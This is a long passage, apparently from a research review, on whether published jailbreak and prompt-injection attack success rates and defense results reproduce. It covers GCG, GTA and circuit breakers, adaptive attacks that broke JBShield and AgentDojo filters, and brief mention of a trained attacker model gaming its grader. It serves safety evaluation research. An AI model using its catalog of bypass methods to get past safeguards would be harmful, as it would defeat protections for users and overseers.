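Fang and colleagues also checked whether some rebuilt attacks worked the same way as the originals. In a test of one attack on three requests, the original and rebuilt versions succeeded and failed on the same requests. A manual review of four other attacks found no major differences, although the rebuilt ReNeLLM kept one temperature setting constant while the original varied it from call to call. In their conference slides, Fang and colleagues call these targeted checks, "not an exhaustive trace proof for all 30 modules".

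### What papers leave out

Tests on five attacks measure more directly how much a paper's text leaves out. The mean ASR was 66.5% when the agents had only the paper and 86.3% when they also had the official code (see the first section). Results vary widely between attacks. The table gives text-only rates calculated from the published differences.

| Attack | Published ASR | Rebuilt from text alone | Rebuilt from text and code |
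|---|---|---|---|
| EquaCode | 87.1% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| ABJ | 82.1% | 81.8% | 87.0% |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 54.3% | 64.4% |
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 53.2% | 88.0% |
| GTA | 100% | 51.4% | 100% |

GTA's success rate fell by almost half when it was rebuilt without the official code. The attack runs over several turns of conversation and needs the most code of all the rebuilt attacks. A researcher who had only the paper could have concluded that the published 100% success rate was false. For simpler attacks, the paper's text was nearly enough to reproduce the published results.

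Access to the code made every attack stronger, but it didn't always bring the result closer to the published one. For EquaCode, ABJ and SATA-ELP, the text-only version was closer. The released code may differ from the code that produced the published figures, or the agents may have improved on the released code. Running the released code unchanged would help distinguish these explanations.

The result also depends on which model plans the rebuild of the attack. When Fang and colleagues replaced their planning model, Gemini 3 Pro, with Kimi K2.5, GTA's ASR fell from 100% to 46% and ReNeLLM's from 72.4% to 54.0%, while that of a simpler attack, PUZZLED, rose slightly from 79.2% to 82.0%. GTA reached 94% with no planning agent, so it did worse with a poor plan than with no plan. ReNeLLM's published rate of 58.9% lies within the range of its rebuilds, so the 13.5-point gap in the main test is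 weak evidence that the ReNeLLM paper understated the attack.

The repair pass improved five of the six attacks but not ISA, whose core logic already matched the official code. Judging by the repair notes, ISA's remaining 16-point gap seems to come from undocumented settings such as message formatting and the default answer length. These settings can change an ASR by tens of points, as shown in the earlier section on model settings.

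### The Scots Gaelic result

A replication can reproduce a model's compliance without reproducing any harm. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) reported that harmful AdvBench requests worked on GPT-4 43% of the time when translated into Scots Gaelic, compared with less than 1% in the original English. Souly, Lu and colleagues tried to reproduce this result in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), using the earlier paper's main example, a request for bomb-building instructions, and the same translation tool, Google Translate.

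Bowen, Emmons and colleagues sent the original paper's translated request to the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at temperature 0. The answers still varied, so they published three. All three began much like the example in the original paper, which showed only the opening of its answer, but the full answers contained no useful information about explosives. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 gave similar results. The team's article *How to evaluate jailbreak methods* (2024) presents this as the start of their work on better evaluation.

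The attack replicated in a narrow sense, since GPT-4 again complied, but the replication did not support the impression that its answer would help someone build a bomb. Three answers to one request are also too few to establish what the overall success rate should have been. The original paper did not count every non-refusal as a success. It put answers that only translated the request or identified its language in a separate "unclear" category, which made up about 12% of the Scots Gaelic results.

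The 43% may therefore be an accurate count of answers that addressed the request but greatly overstate how many were useful to an attacker. Nguyen and colleagues' translation results fell from 96.0% to 2.7% when the judge checked for useful content, which supports this explanation for weaker models.

### Retests under common settings

Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B, using 313 requests that leading models refuse by default. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 with the StrongREJECT instructions. On GPT-4o, only two individual methods had a mean score above 0.5. The strongest methods included PAIR and persuasive prompts, which both use a language model to write the attack. Most of the others scored far below the success rates reported in their original papers.

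Souly and colleagues conclude that jailbreak papers often exaggerate how well their attacks work. The low scores in their retest don't establish this alone, because the retest used newer models for many attacks, different requests, and a graded score instead of a success rate. Their comparison of scoring methods is stronger evidence. Five people rated 1,361 answers from 17 jailbreaks, and the median rating was used as each answer's human score. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores from a word list were 0.48 higher than the human scores, while scores from the StrongREJECT instructions were only 0.01 higher. An older paper that counted every non-refusal as a success could easily have overstated how well its attack worked.

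Jailbreaks may also make a model's answers worse. Souly and colleagues tested this on Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, so that only the quality of the answers could vary. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals in other models tended to produce less useful answers from Dolphin. GPT-4o also did worse on ordinary exam questions after the researchers rewrote them with the same jailbreaks. A judge that checks only for refusals would miss this loss of quality.

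The counting rule also made a large difference in the same retest. Most of the 37 methods did poorly individually, but if an attacker could use the best one for each request, the mean score would be at least 0.95 on every model. The models were thus highly vulnerable to someone willing to try all 37 methods.

HarmBench was an earlier attempt to compare attacks under the same conditions. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different evaluation setups in ten previous papers, and the papers had little overlap in the attacks they compared. They ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defenses, using a standard set of requests, greedy decoding and the same limit on answer length. No attack worked well against every target, and no defense stopped every attack.

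*JailbreakRadar* (2025) compared 17 attacks using the same 160 requests, which Chouldechova and colleagues later used for their baseline without a jailbreak. The comparison was still unequal because LAA, which ranked first on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with an 88% success rate, had about 50 attempts per request. Plain requests already succeeded 31% of the time, so the attacks weren't responsible for all of the measured success.

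Jailbreak Foundry also tested its 30 rebuilt attacks under common settings, using AdvBench requests and a GPT-4o judge on ten models. The mean ASR ranged from 78.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 9.1% on gpt-oss-120b. Individual attacks varied even more. EquaCode reached 100% on GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 2% on gpt-oss-120b. TAP, which had reached 86% on GPT-4o in the matched test, scored 0% on GPT-5.1.

The target model also changed which kind of attack looked better. On GPT-4, attacks that learn from the target's answers averaged 71.5%, and attacks that sample independent variants averaged 45.0%. On GPT-5.1, the first group averaged 26.8% and the second 50.9%. With only six attacks in the first group and five in the second, this is stronger evidence that rankings depend on the target than that either approach is better overall. The attacks also kept the budgets from their own papers, so the settings were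 not fully equal.

### GCG on Llama 2 in five studies

GCG's results on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model show how far apart published figures for one attack and one model can be.

| Study | Requests | Attack and judging | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GCG paper | AdvBench requests not used in the search | One shared suffix, fitted to 25 other requests | 84% |
| Original GCG paper | AdvBench | A separate suffix for each request | 56% |
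| *Improved Generation* | AdvBench | Shared suffixes | 26.7% on average |
| *Improved Generation* | HarmBench | Shared suffixes | 56.9% on average |
| Beyer and colleagues | 100 from HarmBench | A separate suffix for each request, 250 steps; any suffix tried may succeed | 91% |
| Wan and colleagues | 520 | A person judged the answers | 4.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 100 of its own | A separate suffix for each request, 500 steps; greedy decoding, 150-token answers, Llama 3 70B as judge | 3% |

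The 84% comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), the paper that introduced GCG. The shared suffix had a higher rate than suffixes fitted to single requests, even though it might seem harder to find. Later researchers had less success with shared suffixes. *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (2024), the source of the third and fourth rows, reports an AdvBench average of 26.7%, along with 0.4% and 55.8%, which appear to be the worst and best results from repeated runs. If so, someone who ran GCG once could have reported almost any rate between those two without changing a setting.

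HarmBench standardized the requests and answer length, but studies that use its requests can still differ in how they count successes. The 91% in the table is the share of requests for which at least one suffix from the search worked.

*JailbreakBench* describes its GCG results as "slightly lower" than earlier ones, but on Llama 2 the success rate fell from 56% to 3%. The paper attributes the difference mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge. The evidence for harder requests is weak. In the benchmark's breakdown, attacks had fairly similar success rates on requests from AdvBench and from other sources, although only 18 of the 100 requests came from AdvBench. *Improved Generation* found that GCG did better on HarmBench requests than on AdvBench ones, so newer requests aren't always harder.

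The judge is a more plausible explanation. The original paper used a word list. When the JailbreakBench team compared judges on 300 labeled examples, a word list agreed with experts only 56% of the time, while the judge they chose agreed more than 90% of the time. Wan and colleagues, whose annotator read the answers, also got 4.2%, close to JailbreakBench's 3%. But the studies differ in other ways, and none of them changed one setting at a time between the 56% and 3% results, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

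On the same 100 requests, a random-search attack, which other papers call LAA, reached 90%, so the 3% doesn't mean that Llama 2 resisted attacks in general. Park and colleagues measured only 2% for LAA on this model, also with greedy decoding. JailbreakBench started the search from a suffix prepared in advance, and a difference in this starting point might explain much of the gap.

JailbreakBench publishes its attack prompts and the model's answers, so other researchers could test the judge explanation by grading the 100 Llama 2 answers with the original word list, without running GCG again. A result near 56% would show that the judge was responsible for most of the difference, while a result near 3% would suggest that the attack or the model's settings were responsible.

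### Does the code run?

Researchers who want to rerun a published test may find that its code is missing or broken. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined all 31 benchmarks they could find for jailbreaks, hallucination and prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads) from late 2022 to late 2024. Two researchers separately tried to run each benchmark, with a four-hour limit on setup and debugging, and the team kept the better result.

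| Result | All 31 benchmarks | 12 jailbreak benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Ran as supplied | 12 | 4 |
| Ran after changes | 9 | 4 |
| Did not run | 3 | 1 |
| No public code | 7 | 3 |

These counts come from the paper's percentages. Chu and colleagues write that 61% of the repositories needed changes before they would run, but that share also includes benchmarks that had no code or never ran. Of the 24 benchmarks with code, half ran without changes. The usual problems were incompatible software versions and file paths that existed only on the original authors' computers. Successful attempts took about two hours on average.

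Chu and colleagues warn that different researchers may repair the same benchmark in different ways and then publish results that aren't comparable. Such discrepancies are most likely when a repair changes the model interface or how the software prepares the data. Correcting a file path usually wouldn't affect the attack success rate, so we can't infer the share of wrong results from the share of broken code.

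Experiments in papers that introduce attacks or defenses may be harder to rerun than those in benchmark papers. Chu and colleagues found official code for 87% of the benchmark papers but only 44% of 382 other papers on the same three topics. They used one index to match papers with code, so they may have missed some code.

Formal reproducibility studies in neighboring fields found similar problems. In *From Runnable to Verifiable*, Chen (2026) reports a preregistered audit of research that uses language models to confirm software vulnerabilities. Of 104 papers, 59 had accessible code or other materials. Chen tried to run the materials from 18 papers and completed the workflow described in the paper for ten of them. Repairing only the software environment allowed one more workflow to run to completion.

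Working code isn't enough to replicate a result if the settings are missing. *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (2025) covers 177 software engineering papers that use language models. Only half reported text generation settings such as temperature, though the share rose from 31% in 2023 to 58% in 2025.

Publishing everything also has a drawback. Chu and colleagues counted 1,803 successful jailbreak answers in JailbreakBench's public archive and criticized the lack of ethical warnings or access controls. But the same archive would let other researchers regrade the GCG answers.

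### Close replication and large sensitivity

Jailbreak Foundry typically finds a gap of six points between replicated and published attack success rates (ASRs), while other tests find changes of 50 points or more. These findings are compatible because the tests hold different things constant. A matched replication tries to measure the same quantity as the original, so the remaining gap should come from chance, missing details and mistakes. Changing the model, judge or number of attempts usually changes the quantity that the ASR estimates.

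DeepInception, the fixed science-fiction template, shows both effects. Its published ASR on GPT-4 was 41.6%. The rebuilt version scored 42.0% on GPT-4 with the same kind of judge, but 0% on GPT-5.1. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, its ASR on three small models was 66.0%, 0% or 37.3%, depending on the judge. A reader couldn't have predicted the GPT-5.1 or small-model results from the close replication on GPT-4.

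A close replication also doesn't show that the judge was accurate. Suppose an attack truly succeeds on 10% of requests, and the judge labels 90% of real successes correctly but also counts 30% of failures as successes. The expected ASR is 0.9 × 10% + 0.3 × 90% = 36%. A second team that rebuilt the attack perfectly and used the same judge would also get about 36%, 26 points above the true rate. Grading a sample of the first team's model answers by hand would reveal this error without rebuilding the attack.

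## Do published defense results hold up under stronger tests?

Most published defenses do much worse than their papers reported when researchers retest them with stronger attacks. One successful jailbreak proves that a defense has a weakness, but a low attack success rate (ASR) can mean either that the defense works or that the attack was weak, badly tuned or stopped too early.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 Mini without a defense on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model handles tasks such as email and travel bookings while an attacker hides instructions in the material it reads (prompt injection). The benchmark's fixed attack never succeeded, but a search attack with up to 800 attempts per task succeeded 75% of the time. Anyone who added a useless defense to this model and ran only the fixed attack could therefore have reported a 0% attack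 success rate.

A test of a defense should first show that the attack works without the defense. Even if it does, it may fail against the defense only because nobody designed it for that defense. Researchers design or tune an adaptive attack using knowledge of the defense they are testing.

### The precedent from image classifiers

Researchers who study image classifiers encountered this problem years earlier, with attacks that change an image very slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that some defenses seemed robust only because they disrupted the gradients that standard attacks follow. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that most papers proposing defenses "are quickly shown to be incorrect".

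*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), by Tramèr and colleagues, describes a separate attack for each of thirteen defenses. The researchers read each defense's paper for reasons the defense might fail, then based the attack on those reasons. They chose which defenses to present without regard to the results, so the set isn't limited to the worst failures.

An attack can also be weak because of a programming mistake. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a test that plants a known weakness in a classifier and measures how often the attack finds it. The attack behind one published defense scored 0.04, below the pass mark of 0.95, because part of the classifier kept changing during the attack. After the researchers improved the evaluation, the defended classifier's accuracy under attack fell from 60.15% to at most 1%. *Evaluating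 the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) points out that retests can have bugs too.

Researchers who study attacks on image models can agree on a limit, such as how far an attack may change each pixel. Beyer and colleagues note that no such standard exists for language models, where an attacker can write anything. Researchers making claims about a language-model defense therefore have to specify the attacker's access, knowledge and search budget.

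### Twelve defenses retested in 2025

Nasr and colleagues retested 12 defenses, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero. They used four kinds of attack:

| Attack | Budget | Access and knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Search by a language model | Up to 800 attempts per task | Saw the system's output and, for filters, the risk score |
| Attacker model trained by trial and error | 32 sessions of five attempts per request | Saw the output and had the methods section of the defense's paper |
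| Gradient search, based on GCG | Not stated | Needed the model's weights; used on one defense |
| Human competition | More than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes | Saw the model's actions, but didn't know which defense was present |

Only two of the 12 defenses, RPO and circuit breakers, were tested against jailbreaks. RPO adds an optimized protective text to the prompt. The trained attacker reached an ASR of 98% against it, and the gradient search reached 96%. Circuit breakers are a form of training that disrupts a model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful content. The trained attacker reached 100% against them. The other ten defenses were tested against prompt injection, so *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) incorrectly describes the study as breaking 12 jailbreak defenses at rates above 90%.

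The prompt-injection results are still useful because they include the same attacks on undefended models. The table shows two of the four models tested. "Tasks completed" is the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro finished when it was not under attack.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search attack | Tasks completed |
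|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |

On Gemini, MELON and PIGuard stop the fixed attack on every task but fail against the search on most tasks. The Protect AI rates exclude tasks that became impossible because the filter deleted the data the attacker wanted, so they make the filter look somewhat weaker than it was.

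Spotlighting, a defense based on prompts, cut the search attack's success on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, although Nasr and colleagues conclude in their summary that such defenses are no more robust than an undefended model. With about 80 tasks, the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain a gap that large. But the researchers ran only one search per task, and they report that results vary a lot between runs. They expect that a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't test this.

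An attack can succeed more often when the attacker knows how the defense works. On Llama 3.3 70B protected by MELON, the search attack had a success rate of 76% without any information about the defense and 95% with full knowledge of it. Most of the success in this case came from persistent search, and knowledge of the defense added 19 percentage points.

As a group, people did better than the automated search. At least one participant succeeded on each of 29 combinations of task, model and defense, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. This comparison favors the humans because it counts the best result from up to several hundred people. The best participant who tried all 29 reached 75%, one or two combinations more than the search.

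Nasr and colleagues also left out of their 12 defenses any system that fixes its plan of action before reading untrusted material, because the attack would be guaranteed to fail on most of the selected tasks. Such systems can handle fewer kinds of task, but without them, the study can't show that every defense fails.

### Circuit breakers and the attack's settings

An earlier retest of circuit breakers shows how much the settings of a single attack can affect the results. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) had tested the defense against several attacks, including one that directly changes the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent input tokens inside the model. Embedding attacks require access to the model's weights, and a user could not type the altered embeddings into a chat window.

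*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) kept the same kind of attack and the original evaluation code. It changed the optimization method and the starting text, and sampled 20 answers per request during the attack instead of judging only one.

| Version of the attack | Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
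| New optimization method and starting text | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 answers per request | 100% | 100% |

About half of the increase came from better settings and the other half from more answers. The second half is partly due to a change in the counting rule, since one harmful answer among 20 counted as a success. But the 57.2% and 51.7% results already show that the original test badly underestimated this attack.

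The final version of the attack also reached a 100% success rate on three ordinary models without circuit breakers. An attack that always succeeds can't be used to tell whether one model is harder to break than another. Schwinn and Geisler call the attack an unrealistically strong test for closed models and consider it mainly relevant to models with public weights.

That reply only partly defends the method, because Nasr and colleagues later reached a 100% attack success rate with text alone. In the tail-aware study described earlier, ordinary GCG broke Llama 3 with circuit breakers on only 11% of requests, even with 50 answers per request. The studies differ in more than the attack, but a reader who saw only the GCG result would have greatly overestimated the protection.

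### Retests from 2026

JBShield is a defense that monitors a model's internal activity and flags a prompt when two scores exceed their thresholds. Its published attack success rate on Llama 3 8B was 0%. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) gave GCG a new objective that accounted for the detector and ran it for 600 steps with access to the weights. Across five configurations, the attack succeeded on an average of 46.2% of requests, and on 53.4% in the most successful configuration. Against the full version of JBShield, which is also meant to correct the model's behavior, the attack success rate was up to 30.7%.

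According to Derya and Sunar, JBShield's developers included adaptive attacks in the tests behind their original 0% result, using an objective modified to evade the detector. An adaptive test can therefore still use a weak attack, and a defense's developers may miss an approach that others find.

The same caution applies to Derya and Sunar's proposed replacement, a detector that checks internal activity at several layers of the model. Their best attack on it, made with full knowledge of its design, succeeded on only 7% of requests and took 13 times as much computation. This is better evidence than a test with old attacks, but Derya and Sunar designed both the defense and the attack.

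#### Five defenses against 13 attacks

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, tested five defenses on two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They measured the defense success rate, which is the share of an attack's successes that a defense removes:

(ASR without the defense − ASR with the defense) / ASR without the defense

The results depended heavily on the attack. On Mistral, Llama Guard blocked 99% of LAA's successful attacks but only 21% of those by ActorBreaker, which spreads a request over several turns. ActorBreaker's ASR was 76% without a defense, so it would still be about 60% with Llama Guard. Researchers who tested only LAA could have concluded that Llama Guard stops nearly all jailbreaks.

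A relative measure can also hide how much a defense achieves. A safety prompt reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of Best-of-N on Llama 3 by 100%, but the ASR was only 11% to begin with. Against ReNeLLM on Mistral, the prompt reduced the ASR by only 37% in relative terms, which was a drop of 34 percentage points.

Hidden State Guard, the strongest of the five, cut the successes of 11 of the 13 attacks by at least 96% on both models. Like JBShield, it reads the model's internal activity, and none of the 13 attacks was designed to evade it. Xu and colleagues write that defenses of this kind still need adaptive tests. JBShield's result worsened from 0% to 46.2%, which is a good reason not to treat the current figures as final.

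#### Old attacks of a different kind

A retest can find a gap without an adaptive attack. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested six defenses on six open models with 100 jailbreak prompts that were already public. The prompts are fluent text, such as role-play, while many defenses target the strange-looking suffixes that GCG produces.

One of the six is a filter that blocks text with high perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is according to a language model. In the filter's original paper, nearly 90% of GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. In the retest, the filter detected nothing in 3,000 records. Those records come from only 100 prompts, so they are not independent, but even zero detections in 100 independent tests would make a true detection rate above 4% unlikely.

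The original paper's claim still holds because it covered only attacks with unusual text, but the result doesn't extend to jailbreaks in general. SmoothLLM, which randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote, has a similar limit. It cut GCG's attack success rate to below 1%, but changing characters increased the rate for the fluent prompts.

Some of these defenses come with a mathematical guarantee against certain kinds of attack, including attacks that were never tested. Erase-and-Check deletes tokens from the end of a prompt and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If an attacker adds a suffix no longer than the deletion limit, one version will be the original harmful request, so the defense detects it at least as often as the filter would without the suffix. This guarantee holds even if the suffix comes from an adaptive attack, but it does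 not cover a harmful request disguised as a story. In the retest, deleting more text made no difference to the ASR.

The audit is fairer to some defenses than to others. For a monitor that watches whole conversations, the original paper didn't specify when to stop a conversation, so Pratap and colleagues had to choose a rule. Their version missed 87.9% of successful jailbreaks, but one built by the original developers might have performed differently.

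### Training on the phrases used in the test

A defense can also look stronger than it is when its training data resembles the test. GCG and several other attacks try to make the model start its answer with a preset opening, which usually begins "Sure, here". Training a model never to start that way may block these attacks while leaving it almost as willing to give harmful answers that begin differently.

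Beyer and colleagues give the example of R2D2, a model that the HarmBench team trained against GCG. R2D2 also resists AutoDAN, which, like GCG, tries to make the model begin its reply with a preset phrase. It remains vulnerable to PAIR, which relies much less on such a phrase. Testing R2D2 with only GCG and AutoDAN would appear to confirm the defense twice independently, although both results depend on the attacks' shared reliance on a preset phrase.

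A small experiment by Beyer and colleagues suggests that the problem isn't limited to R2D2. They asked several models for a blog post about a software library and measured the probability each model assigned to an answer beginning "Sure, here's a blog post". Circuit breakers and two other safety-trained models assigned it an extremely low probability, even though the request was harmless. These models probably learned to avoid the wording itself. The experiment used only one request, so it can't show how much this avoidance lowers published success rates.

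To avoid this problem, Beyer and colleagues recommend using separate data for training and testing and regularly releasing new test requests. Separate requests won't be enough if the attacks all try to make the model begin its answer with the same template, so the test also needs attacks that target different openings or none at all.

### Moving a filter's threshold

A filter typically gives each prompt a risk score and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests.

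Suppose harmless requests have an average score of 30, known attacks 60, and a new kind of attack 40. Scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. The model complies with 60% of the attacks that get past the filter.

| Threshold | Harmless requests blocked | ASR, known attacks | ASR, new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 50 | 2.3% | 9.5% | 50.5% |
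| 45 | 6.7% | 4.0% | 41.5% |
| 40 | 15.9% | 1.4% | 30.0% |
| 30 | 50.0% | 0.1% | 9.5% |

Moving the threshold from 50 to 40 cuts the ASR of known attacks from 9.5% to 1.4%. In a service with a million harmless requests a day, the change would also block about 136,000 more of them. A paper that reported only the 1.4% would make the same filter look much better than it does at 50. Against the new attacks, no threshold in the table gets the ASR below 10% without blocking half of all harmless requests.

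The real filters in the AgentDojo tests show a similar trade-off. PIGuard lowered the search attack's success on Gemini from 100% to 71%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 74% to 39%. PromptGuard left the model almost as useful as before but stopped almost no attacks. Beyer and colleagues found that many papers on defenses test general ability but not overrefusal, so readers often can't tell whether a defense that lowers the attack success rate also makes the model refuse harmless requests.

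Experimenters can also make a filter look better by choosing its threshold after seeing the test scores. If they set it just below the lowest-scoring of n attacks, the filter will block all n and the measured ASR will be 0%. A new attack from the same source would still have a 1 in n + 1 chance of scoring lower than all of them, which is 9% for ten attacks and 2% for 50. With a reasonably large test set, this underestimate is small compared with the effect of switching to a different kind of attack, as the last column of the table shows.

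JBShield's developers calibrated it on examples from the same family of attacks that it then had to detect. Derya and Sunar point out that this assumes the defender knows in advance which attack is coming. They calibrate their own detector using only ordinary harmless and harmful prompts.

### Judges that make different mistakes on defended models

Defenses can change how a model writes, and a judge that works well on ordinary answers may miss more of the harmful answers from a defended model. The defense then looks more effective than it is. For example, suppose an attack succeeds on 40% of requests with or without a defense, and the judge wrongly counts 5% of failed attacks as successes in both cases. If the judge recognizes 90% of real successes on the ordinary model but only 60% on the defended one, the formula from the section on judges gives ASRs of 39% and 27%. The defense appears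 to lower the ASR by 12 points, even though it has no effect on the true success rate.

Errors can also make a defense look weaker than it is. The paper that introduced Best-of-N, cited by Beyer and colleagues, found more false positives (responses wrongly counted as successful jailbreaks) on models with circuit breakers than on ordinary models. Without a manual check, a comparison would have exaggerated how often the models with circuit breakers fail.

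Schwinn and Geisler checked the judge's labels by reading answers from models with circuit breakers. Among the answers they read, three of the 20 labeled safe were harmful, and one labeled harmful was not. They didn't read a similar sample from undefended models, so the check can't show whether the defense made the judge less accurate.

Nasr and colleagues also found that their trained attacker learned to get high scores without achieving the real goal. They checked all successful attacks by hand, which makes their high success rates much more credible.

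### Does a defense have to stop every attacker?

Defenders can reply that real attackers don't have unlimited time, computing power or knowledge. Nasr and colleagues didn't limit computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how hard that would be. They argue that a defense shouldn't count as secure if someone can break it in a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors.

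The results suggest that many of the attacks needed few resources. Against Gemini with Spotlighting, the search typically took only 14 attempts to first succeed, almost the same as the 13 it took without a defense. A patient person could make that many attempts by hand. It is less realistic to assume that an attacker can see a filter's risk score, since a company wouldn't normally show it to users.

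Raising the number of attempts an attack needs can still be valuable if failed attempts have consequences. PIGuard increased the typical number on Gemini from 13 to 46, which understates the effect because it leaves out tasks on which the search never succeeded. Suppose a company detects 10% of failed attempts and suspends the account at the first detection. An attacker who fails 12 times before succeeding has a 28% chance of avoiding suspension, but one who fails 45 times has a chance below 1%. The benefit is smaller if attackers can easily open new accounts, and it disappears if they run the model on their own computers or copy a prompt that someone else has found.

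Companies can also combine several defenses. Xin, Chen and colleagues, in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, criticize earlier jailbreak tests for examining models without the filters that usually surround them. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that comparative studies have found no single best defense, and tests combinations. If two filters each miss 20% of attacks and their misses are independent, together they would miss 4%. But an adaptive attacker can search for prompts that pass both, and Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several filters combined.

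Even so, they consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. A fixed set of public jailbreaks is a reasonable test of that limited claim, because many people will copy a prompt they find online. But the result is misleading when a paper presents it as evidence that the defense would stop someone who keeps trying.

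## Which settings do AI companies and government testers disclose?

AI companies publish jailbreak results in system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. In early September 2026, Anthropic published one for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI published one for GPT-6 Astra. Both companies usually make clear whether the model's protective filters were on during jailbreak tests, but they give few details about sampling, judges or the number of requests.

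Both companies have since released successors, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describe. The September results don't carry over to these newer models. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI found jailbreak resistance had worsened in the GPT-6.2 models and adjusted which high-risk requests those models refuse.

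### Five tests in two system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two versions of one model. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has filters against misuse in areas such as biology and hacking. Mythos 5.1 is for vetted users and has the same weights but looser filters. The table compares two of Anthropic's tests with three from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A dash means the written description of the test doesn't give the setting, though another part of the card or an earlier card might.

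| Setting | Anthropic: plain harmful requests | Anthropic: automated attacker, hacking tasks | OpenAI: fixed jailbreak prompts | OpenAI: jailbreaks over several turns | OpenAI: Gray Swan prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 16 policy areas, 7 languages | Ransomware, data theft and other listed categories | Biology, violence and hacking; written to break older GPT models | Attackers from internal red teaming | Attacks from 2026 competitions |
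| Size | – | – | – | – | 1,810 attacks |
| Attempts | – | 8 runs per model | – | Results for different numbers of attempts | 1, 10 or 15 |
| Attacker's budget | No attack | 400 calls per session | No search during the test | Set by the number of attempts | Up to 15 attempts |
| System prompt | None, or the one on claude.ai | – | – | – | – |
| Sampling | Reasoning on; no temperature | – | – | – | – |
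| Judge | Deliberately strict; not named | Automated check that the attack achieved its goal | – | Scores how much the answer could help; not named | – |
| Filters | Off | On | Off | Off | "Safeguards-enabled" version |
| Uncertainty | Margins, undefined | Error bars | 95% intervals | – | – |

None of the five descriptions gives a temperature or names a grading model. OpenAI reports how much reasoning it allowed the model in several of its alignment tests, but its description of the jailbreak tests omits this setting.

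The missing details about judges matter least for Anthropic's hacking tasks. Software checks those tasks for a concrete result, such as an encrypted folder, so the verdict depends much less on how a judge interprets an answer.

### The same model with and without a system prompt

Anthropic sent its models plain harmful requests, first with no system prompt and then on claude.ai, its chat site, which adds safety instructions. The table gives the share of responses that did not help with the harmful request.

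| Model | No system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% ± 0.73 | 99.53% ± 0.08 |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% ± 0.16 | 98.54% ± 0.14 |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% ± 0.15 | 99.20% ± 0.07 |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% ± 0.21 | 99.54% ± 0.07 |

Without a system prompt, 5.33% of Fable 5.1's responses were harmful, the highest share of the four models. On claude.ai, its share was 0.47%, practically tied for the lowest. A company that builds a product on the model with its own system prompt can't assume it will get the lower figure.

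The 5.33% figure also depends on a strict judge. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from requests about illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. In one case it declined to name a dose but described how to make an injection safer. Many of the responses the judge counted as harmful discouraged drug use.

Anthropic doesn't define the margins beside the table. If they are 95% intervals for independent answers, ±0.73 corresponds to about 3,600 answers for Fable 5.1, and ±0.16 to about 53,000 for Opus 5. Either Anthropic tested Fable 5.1, the newer model, on far fewer answers, or it calculated the margins differently. Publishing the number of answers would show which is true.

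### Requests chosen for their difficulty

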